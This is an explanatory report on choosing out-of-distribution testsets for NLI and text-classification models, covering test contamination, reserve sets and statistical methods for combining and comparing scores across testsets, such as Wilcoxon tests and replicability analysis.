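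Researchers can measure known shortcuts directly on held-out SQuAD questions, without an OOD testset. The main reason to use OOD testsets is to find failures that nobody has listed yet. There is no measure for those failures, so nobody can say which single testset would be enough.

### What should differ between the testsets?

Using several testsets helps only if they can expose different failures. Suppose a model fails under 30% of the kinds of change it will meet. A testset with one kind of change, picked at random, has a 70% chance of missing the problem. Three testsets with unrelated kinds of change have a 34% chance (0.7³) of all missing it, and five have a 17% chance. But three testsets that all involve the same kind of change still have a 70% chance of missing it.

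Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides shifts into two kinds by splitting the features of a text x into background features b(x) and semantic features s(x). For a label y,

p(b(x) | y) = p(b(x)), but p(s(x) | y) ≠ p(s(x))

A background shift changes features that don't depend on the label. In a move from film reviews to book reviews, for example, "book" replaces "movie", but words of praise such as "beautifully" stay much the same. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, a category it wasn't trained on.

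The paper treats moves between SNLI, MNLI and RTE as mostly background shift, and concludes that models tend to generalise well under it. RoBERTa-base finetuned on MNLI fell from 84.8% to 80.4% on SNLI and 76.5% on RTE. But background shift isn't always harmless. When finetuned on SNLI instead, RoBERTa-base fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on RTE.

HANS fits neither category well, because its vocabulary is plain and its labels are familiar, but word overlap no longer predicts those labels. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) make a more fitting distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*. They separate systematic differences in the data, such as a new domain, from distorted features, which a model learns from spurious patterns in its training data. Standard testsets mostly test the effect of systematic differences, and challenge sets mostly test for distorted features,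 so a selection needs both kinds of testset.

A third scheme is the GenBench taxonomy, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2023) set out in *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP*. Three of its questions are useful for choosing testsets:

- **What changes?** In a covariate shift, the inputs are new but the rule for labelling them is the same. In a label shift, the same input can have a different correct label. SICK's stricter notion of contradiction is a label shift, and a test of generalisation should normally avoid those.
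- **Where does the change come from?** It can be a natural difference between two collections of text, or somebody can have generated it, as with HANS.
- **Which stage of training is the test data being compared with?** A testset can differ from the finetuning data but not from the pretraining data.

### A protocol for choosing: BOSS

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, criticise earlier benchmarks for mostly choosing datasets at random or by popularity. They propose a fixed procedure instead, and used it to build BOSS, a benchmark with one training dataset and three OOD testsets for each of five tasks. For sentiment analysis it worked like this:

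1. They collected candidate datasets from three public sources, dropped those from before 2010, and converted the remaining seven to the same three labels (positive, negative and neutral).
2. They looked for a large and varied training dataset. Two candidates had no neutral examples and two were too small. They chose Amazon, which has reviews of 29 kinds of product.
3. They measured how similar the datasets are. A language model turned each text into a vector, and the similarity of two datasets is the cosine between their average vectors.
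4. They finetuned T5-large on Amazon and tested it on every candidate.
5. They allowed at most one dataset per source of text. Within each source, they discarded candidates too similar to the training data and gave priority to the one with the largest drop in accuracy.

| Candidate | Source | Similarity to Amazon | T5-large accuracy | Chosen as testset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 100 | 90.9% | (training data) |
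| DSC | product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6% | no |
| DynaSent | adversarial examples | 57.3 | 47.4% | yes |
| Yelp | product reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% | no |
| IMDb | film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% | no |
| SST | film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% | yes |
| SemEval | tweets | 24.7 | 49.9% | yes |

The similarity measure is useful for finding near-duplicate datasets. IMDb and SST have a similarity of 84.6, although researchers often train on one and test on the other. But similarity doesn't predict difficulty. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than IMDb is, yet T5-large scores 45 points lower on DynaSent than on IMDb.

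Choosing the hardest set from each source affects how well a model appears to generalise. T5-large averages 57% on the three chosen testsets and 93% on the three rejected ones, though two of the rejected sets are easier because they have no neutral examples. The model would seem to barely generalise if tested only on the chosen sets, and to generalise very well if tested only on the rejected ones. BOSS is therefore suited to exposing failures, but it can't be used to estimate how accurate a model will be on typical new data. Kordi and colleagues recommend evaluation data with a range of difficulties, which would include some sets that BOSS rejects.

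A large drop in performance can also have causes other than poor generalisation. For question answering, BOSS uses AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SearchQA. The first two were among the most informative testsets in the study of shortcuts, but SearchQA was one of the two poor ones. BOSS's careful protocol still selected this weak measure of shortcut reliance, possibly because SearchQA's odd format makes it hard. For most tasks, BOSS also measured difficulty only with T5-large, so different sets may be hard for other models.

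Researchers can catch most of these problems before adopting a testset by relabelling a sample to check for a different labelling rule, and by comparing the format of some inputs with the training data. If they want to expose failures, they can drop saturated testsets. If they want to predict accuracy in a particular application, the testset that most resembles the application is the most important, even if it is easy. A testset with marked subsets is preferable to otherwise similar ones, because an overall score can hide failures on part of the data, as *Aggregation Hides Out of Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* found.

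### Has the model already seen the testset?

Copies of public testsets can end up in a model's pretraining data. Developers usually try to remove them by searching the data for word sequences that also appear in the testset. This misses semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test example but different wording.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose data are public. They searched about 260 gigabytes, covering 1% of the pretraining data and all of the finetuning data. For each benchmark problem, they found the training texts with the most similar vectors, and a language model judged whether the closest ones were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces,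 a competitive programming site.

They also finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. Accuracy on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, stayed the same. Holding back half of a testset therefore isn't enough for a fair test if the model has trained on the other half. Contamination can also make two testsets give conflicting results, by raising the score on only one of them.

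The size of the effect varied. On MBPP, reworded duplicates raised accuracy by 9 points on the half with duplicates and 7 on the other half, while exact copies raised it by 17 and 2. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded duplicates hardly helped. The team found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's real training data, so the 20-point gain shows what contamination could do, not that it inflated Olmo 3's own score. The study, a preprint, doesn't cover NLI, so the size of the effect on the testsets in the large tables above is unknown.

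Boglioni and colleagues can't settle this either. Their two methods look for signs that a model has memorised particular text, and Spiesberger and colleagues doubt that such methods can detect the effects of semantic duplicates. OLMo2's training data are public, so they could in principle be searched directly, but Boglioni and colleagues found this harder than expected because most tools need an enormous index. They found that the models hadn't memorised the testsets outright, but there could still be a good deal of softer contamination, such as semantic duplicates.

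Contamination makes good scores less trustworthy than bad ones. If a model has seen PAWS and still scores at chance, the failure is real. A good score on an old public testset needs support from a newer testset, ideally one written after the model's training data was collected.

### Keeping some testsets in reserve

Choosing which testsets to publish after seeing the scores compromises the results in much the same way as choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on HANS. The MNLI-trained OPT 30B averages 77.6% on its three best OOD testsets and 50.8% on its three worst, so someone who picked three afterwards could present it as fairly good or as no better than chance. Listing the testsets before running any of them prevents this.

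It helps to divide that list into development sets and reserve sets. The team can look at the development sets as often as it likes, to find errors and compare training methods. It opens the reserve sets only once, after it has made all its choices. If the model does well on the development sets and badly on the reserve sets, the team has probably tuned it to the development sets.

The reserve sets should involve a different kind of shift from the development sets. Holding back a fifth of HANS would only test the model on more sentences from the same templates. Starting with more than one reserve set also helps, because a set becomes a development set once it has influenced the next version of a model. But a team can't learn from mistakes it hasn't looked at, so reserving the only testset that resembles the application would be wasteful.

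A public testset is a weak choice to hold in reserve, because the pretrained model may have been trained on it even if the team never looks at it. New, unpublished examples are better, even if there are only a few hundred.

### A selection for one NLI model

Suppose a company wants a model that reads a contract and a statement, and decides whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The team finetunes a pretrained model on MNLI with all three labels. This would be a reasonable selection:

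| Dataset | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out examples | in-domain baseline | Shows whether the model has learned the training task, and serves for choosing the checkpoint |
| ContractNLI | development | Closest public match to the intended use |
| DNLI | development | Ordinary inference in dialogue, which shows whether a weakness is limited to contracts |
| HANS | development | Tests word-overlap shortcuts |
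| Hard MNLI pairs from Liu and colleagues | development | Test cues in the hypothesis, which HANS can't detect |
| ANLI, round 3 | reserve | Examples that fooled a strong model, not limited to one known shortcut |
| 300 new pairs from the company's own contracts | reserve | The intended use itself, in text that the model is unlikely to have seen |

ContractNLI is one of the three NLI testsets in BOSS. Each premise is a whole contract, much longer than anything in MNLI, so a low score might only mean that the model can't handle long inputs. Testing the model again with just the relevant clauses as the premise would show whether length is the problem. The hypotheses are the same for every contract, so the team should also work out what a model would score by always giving the most common answer to each hypothesis.

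HANS is relevant to legal text because confusing who does what to whom is a serious error in a contract. For example, "The supplier shall compensate the customer" doesn't entail "The customer shall compensate the supplier". When scoring HANS, the team should count both neutral and contradiction as "not entailment", and look separately at the pairs where each shortcut fails.

ANLI scores need careful interpretation when the model is weak. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time and the amount of training data, and found that ANLI accuracy first fell and then rose as MNLI accuracy increased. A small drop on ANLI between two early versions of the model therefore doesn't justify abandoning a training method. This is another reason to leave ANLI until the end.

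People who know contracts should write and label the 300 new pairs, using as many different contracts as possible. With 300 independent pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. That is too imprecise for choosing between two similar models but precise enough to show whether the model is fit for use.

This selection leaves out several familiar testsets. SNLI is saturated for models finetuned on MNLI, WNLI has only 146 test examples, SICK uses a different rule for contradictions, and SciTail has no contradictions. PAWS would need converting from paraphrase detection, and it targets word overlap, which HANS already covers. For a model that compares two versions of the same clause, though, PAWS would be a better choice than HANS, because the model has to judge whether both versions mean the same thing.

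## How should several scores be combined and reported?

Researchers usually want to combine a model's scores on several testsets into one figure, and which model wins can depend on how they combine them. This happens with OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B, which Boglioni and colleagues finetuned on 128 MNLI examples in three runs each. The accuracies and spreads below are from their preprint. The gaps, margins and combined scores were calculated for this report from those figures.

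| Testset | Type | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B | OLMo2's lead | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | in-domain | 89.0 ± 5.9 | 87.4 ± 12.0 | −1.6 | 21.4 |
| SNLI | standard | 86.8 ± 14.2 | 81.8 ± 24.8 | −5.0 | 45.8 |
| WNLI | standard | 50.7 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 12.5 | +17.5 | 20.1 |
| SciTail | standard | 74.7 ± 3.2 | 53.7 ± 9.5 | −21.0 | 16.1 |
| RTE | standard | 71.2 ± 3.2 | 69.2 ± 4.0 | −2.0 | 8.2 |
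| HANS | challenge | 59.3 ± 6.2 | 61.5 ± 7.4 | +2.2 | 15.5 |
| ANLI | challenge | 53.0 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 5.4 | +15.3 | 8.8 |
| PAWS | challenge | 48.6 ± 1.5 | 66.9 ± 2.6 | +18.3 | 4.8 |

The margin is 2.78 × √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' standard deviations over three runs. Only three of the seven OOD gaps are larger than their margins, with OLMo2 ahead on ANLI and PAWS and OPT ahead on SciTail.

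### What each summary assumes

| Summary of the seven OOD scores | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63.5 | 67.1 |
| Mean of the four standard sets | 70.9 | 68.2 |
| Mean of the three challenge sets | 53.6 | 65.6 |
| Mean margin over chance | 13.5 | 17.1 |
| Lowest score | 48.6 | 53.7 |
| Mean rank among the preprint's seven models (1 is best) | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| Testsets won | 3 | 4 |
| Mean residual from in-domain accuracy | +0.3 | +4.5 |

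OLMo2 is ahead on every line except the mean of the standard sets. Every line uses the same few scores, so its seven leads aren't seven separate pieces of evidence in its favour.

**The plain mean** gives a point the same weight on every testset. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, objects that accuracies on different problems may not be comparable, and that one excellent result can offset poor ones elsewhere. He makes an exception for sets of related problems, which arguably covers seven NLI testsets. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) adds that a mean treats easy and hard tasks alike. OPT's mean of 63.5% describes its results poorly, since three scores are above 70% and three are within three points of chance.

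**Means by type of shift** show that OPT's weakness is mostly on challenge sets. Someone who knows what data to expect can weight the standard and challenge means accordingly. OPT has the higher weighted mean only if the standard sets get more than 82% of the weight. The grouping also affects the means, since OLMo2's lead on WNLI counts towards its standard mean even though WNLI's pronoun puzzles are unusual.

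**The margin over chance** changes nothing here, because Boglioni and colleagues give chance as 50% throughout. It matters when testsets have different numbers of labels. An accuracy a can be rescaled to (a − c)/(100 − c), where c is chance, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. An accuracy of 50% then becomes 0 with two labels and 0.25 with three. To correct for uneven labels too, c must be the score for always giving the most common label.

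**The lowest score** is useful when one bad failure would rule a model out. But it can only fall as testsets are added, so a minimum over three testsets can't be compared with a minimum over seven. It is also sensitive to noise. For example, OLMo2's lowest score is 53.7%, on SciTail, where its runs have a spread of 9.5 points.

**The mean rank** doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between scores, and it depends on which other models are in the table. Removing the two smaller OLMo2 models reverses the order of OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B, giving them mean ranks of 1.79 and 2.14, although neither model's scores change. Both smaller models had beaten OPT 30B on WNLI and PAWS, and one had also done so on ANLI, which worsened OPT 30B's mean rank.

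**The number of wins** doesn't depend on other models, but it gives OLMo2's 2.2-point lead on HANS as much weight as its 18.3-point lead on PAWS. If OPT had won on HANS, it would lead 4–3. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends a related method, the Kemeny consensus, which finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results across all testsets. It would rank OLMo2 32B first here, because that model beats each of the others on at least four of the seven testsets.

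**The mean residual** compares a model's OOD scores with those predicted from its in-domain accuracy, so a model with low OOD scores can still have a high mean residual. OLMo2 13B averages only 53.9% on the OOD sets, but its mean residual is +0.8, higher than OPT 30B's.

If a report has room for only one summary, the two means by type are better than the overall mean because they show where each model is weak. The report should also give the individual scores next to whichever summary it uses.

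### Near-duplicates and missing scores

Including near-duplicate testsets in a mean favours whichever model does well on them. For example, if a researcher adds slightly reworded copies of a testset, and each model scores the same on the copies as on the original, the mean shifts towards the model that does better on that testset.

| Testsets in the mean | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
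| Original seven | 63.5 | 67.1 | OLMo2 by 3.6 |
| Plus one near-copy of SciTail | 64.9 | 65.4 | OLMo2 by 0.5 |
| Plus two near-copies of SciTail | 66.0 | 64.1 | OPT by 1.9 |
| Plus two near-copies of PAWS | 60.2 | 67.0 | OLMo2 by 6.9 |

Adding two near-duplicate testsets can change which model wins without adding any information. A researcher might do this by accident, for example by listing ANLI's three rounds as separate testsets, which gives ANLI three times the weight of SciTail. The simplest remedy is to average the near-duplicates first, so that they count as one testset.

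It also helps to recalculate the mean with each testset left out in turn. OLMo2 stays ahead every time, but its lead ranges from 1.2 points without PAWS to 7.7 without SciTail. The SciTail figure is useful because it's unclear how the team treated that testset's labels. Leaving out both PAWS and WNLI puts OPT ahead by 2.1 points.

Missing scores can distort a mean in the same way. If OLMo2 had no SciTail score, its mean over the other six testsets would be 69.3%. Comparing that with OPT's 63.5% over all seven would be unfair, because OPT averages 61.6% on the same six. When many models lack different scores, they may all share few testsets. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) proposes a way to combine rankings when some models have no score for a whole task.

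### Could the difference be luck?

OLMo2's 3.6-point lead in the mean is well within what random variation between training runs could produce. The margin of error for the difference between the two means is about 8 points if a model's scores on different testsets vary independently from run to run, and about 17 if they rise and fall together. The published averages don't show which is closer to the truth, so researchers should calculate the mean separately for each run and publish the spread of those means.

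Pairing the runs can reduce the margin. The researcher finetunes both models on the same samples of training examples, then subtracts one score from the other within each pair. If a poor sample hurts both models, much of its effect cancels out. But pairing leaves fewer independent numbers for estimating the spread, so it needs more than a few runs. On SciTail, if the paired scores had a correlation of 0.8, pairing would raise the margin from 16 to 18 points with three runs and lower it from 6.7 to 5.2 with ten.

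These comparisons concern the testsets the researcher used. Demšar asks more broadly whether one method tends to beat another across datasets in general. His tests treat each dataset as a single observation, so seven testsets give a sample of seven however many examples they contain, and running each one three times doesn't increase the sample to 21.

The simplest test he describes is the sign test, which uses only the number of wins. If two models were equally good, each would win a given testset half the time. With seven testsets, a model has to win all seven to be significantly better at the 5% level, and OLMo2 wins four. With five testsets, no result is good enough, because one model or the other would win all five 6.25% of the time by luck. (Demšar's table, labelled two-tailed, accepts five wins out of five, but its values match a one-tailed test.)

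For two models, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also takes some account of the size of the gaps:

1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each testset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest.
3. Add up the ranks of the testsets each model won.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a table of critical values.

OPT scored higher than OLMo2 on RTE, SNLI and SciTail, which have ranks 1, 3 and 7, so OPT's rank sum is 11. OLMo2's is 17. With seven testsets, the smaller sum must be 2 or less for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 11 and 17 would occur by chance about 69% of the time.

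For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which compares their mean ranks. As a rule of thumb, its usual approximation needs more than ten datasets and more than five models. If the test finds a difference somewhere, two models differ significantly when their mean ranks are at least

q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

apart, where k is the number of models, N is the number of datasets and q comes from a table. For seven models and seven testsets this is 3.4 ranks, and OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B are 0.07 apart. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* describes more powerful methods for comparing every pair of models.

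All these tests assume that the datasets are independent. HANS and PAWS both target word overlap, so treating them as two separate observations overstates the evidence. Researchers also don't pick NLI testsets at random from all possible ones. With fewer than about ten testsets, publishing each gap with its margin is usually more informative than running one of these tests.

### On how many testsets does the lead hold?

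Researchers often test each dataset separately and count the significant wins. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows why this is unreliable. If two models are equally good, each test still has a 5% chance of finding a difference, so the chance of at least one false win is 30% with seven independent tests and 99.4% with 100. In 1,000 simulated comparisons of two equally good methods on 100 datasets, counting produced at least one false win 96.3% of the time.

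Demšar has a different objection to counting only the significant wins, which is that it discards evidence. If one method beat another on 1,000 independent datasets, luck would be an absurd explanation, even if no single win were significant.

The replacement that Dror and colleagues recommend is a replicability analysis, which finds the largest number of datasets on which a researcher can safely claim that one model is better. It works as follows:

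1. For each of the N datasets, calculate a p-value for the claim that model A beats model B. This is the probability of a lead at least this large if A were in fact no better.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the smallest by N, the next by N − 1, and so on.
4. Stop at the first result above 0.05. The number of datasets before that point is the answer.

The analysis has at most a 5% chance of giving too high a number. These are the results for the claim that OLMo2 32B beats OPT 30B, with p-values from the averages and spreads over runs:

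| Testset | p-value | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 0.0002 | 7 | 0.002 |
| ANLI | 0.0042 | 6 | 0.025 |
| WNLI | 0.037 | 5 | 0.18 |
| HANS | 0.36 | 4 | above 1 |

The analysis supports only two wins for OLMo2, although counting significant results would give three. The same analysis in the other direction supports no wins for OPT, because SciTail's p-value of 0.011 becomes 0.078 when multiplied by seven.

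ANLI's place on the list is uncertain. The p-values assume that both models vary equally from run to run, but on ANLI the spread is 1.0 for OPT and 5.4 for OLMo2. Without that assumption, only PAWS passes. ANLI also narrowly fails if the researcher didn't choose a direction beforehand, because the 5% must then be split between the two directions.

This version of the analysis uses the Bonferroni correction, so it works even when the datasets are related. It is the right one here because all of a model's scores come from the same three runs. It also matches the Holm procedure, which Dror and colleagues recommend for identifying the datasets where the lead holds. For independent datasets, they recommend combining the p-values with Fisher's method, which is often more sensitive. When they compared two grammatical parsers on seven kinds of text, Fisher's method showed that one was better on at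 least five, while counting gave two and Bonferroni gave one. But in a simulation that included related datasets, Fisher's method overestimated the number of wins 23.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni.

The p-values have to be one-sided, because a two-sided p-value is also small when a model is clearly worse, so a loss can be counted as a win. Dror and colleagues seem to have used two-sided p-values. They list six languages in which a tagger called MIMICK beats its rival, but their table shows it losing in three of them, Tamil, Basque and Indonesian.

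A replicability analysis has no minimum number of testsets, because the evidence comes from the data behind each p-value, but its results apply only to the testsets included. Dror and colleagues calculated their p-values from variation between test examples, which doesn't show whether a newly trained copy of the model would win again. For finetuned models, variation between runs is often the bigger worry, and three runs are few. If the averages and spreads stayed the same with ten runs each, OLMo2's lead on WNLI and OPT's on SciTail would pass too. Adding very similar testsets doesn't replace more runs, and Dror and colleagues warn that it may only complicate the comparison.

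### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a claim about generalisation. Items marked "recommended" are advice from the named studies, and those marked "inference" follow from the studies' results but don't appear in their advice.

| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| Scores on several OOD testsets | Recommended by Boglioni and colleagues |
| Every testset the team ran, including failures | Inference: publishing only the best results makes a model look better than it is |
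| In-domain accuracy of the same checkpoint | Inference: without it, a model that never learned the task looks like one that failed to generalise |
| Chance level, and the score for always giving the most common label | Inference: a model can beat chance by always giving one answer |
| Accuracy for each label and each marked subset | Inference: an overall score can hide failures on one part |
| Number of runs, with the average and spread | Recommended by Zhou and colleagues |
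| The score of every run | Inference: one of OLMo2 32B's three runs apparently failed on SNLI |
| The rule for choosing checkpoints | Inference: OPT 13B and OPT 30B change places on HANS under different rules |
| Label conversion, and any examples removed | Inference: nobody can interpret the SciTail scores without it |
| Reasons for including or leaving out each testset | A systematic choice is recommended by Yuan and colleagues; writing the list before testing is an inference |
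| A correction for multiple tests, if the report names the testsets on which a model wins | Recommended by Dror and colleagues |

Most of this fits in one table of scores and a paragraph of methods. The scores for individual runs and the accuracy on each label can go in an appendix or a data file.

### Wording the claim

"OPT 30B generalises well after finetuning on MNLI" is too broad for the published scores. A version they support would be:

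> We finetuned OPT 30B on 128 MNLI examples without neutral pairs, in three runs, and kept the checkpoints with the best MNLI accuracy. The model averaged 89% on MNLI, 87% on SNLI, 75% on SciTail and 71% on RTE, where guessing gives 50%. SNLI accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The model scored 59% on HANS and was within three points of chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS.

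This is longer, but a reader can tell what kinds of data the model handled and where it failed, without the word "generalises". If it must be shorter, "transfers from MNLI to SNLI and RTE, but not to PAWS" is still much better than the original. It leaves out SciTail because a good score there may only mean that the model often answers "Yes".

The claim that OLMo2 32B generalises better than OPT 30B needs similar treatment. OLMo2 scored 18 points higher on PAWS and probably did better on ANLI. OPT was 21 points ahead on SciTail, but that result is doubtful until the team publishes how it handled the labels. On the other four testsets, three runs are too few to tell which model is better.
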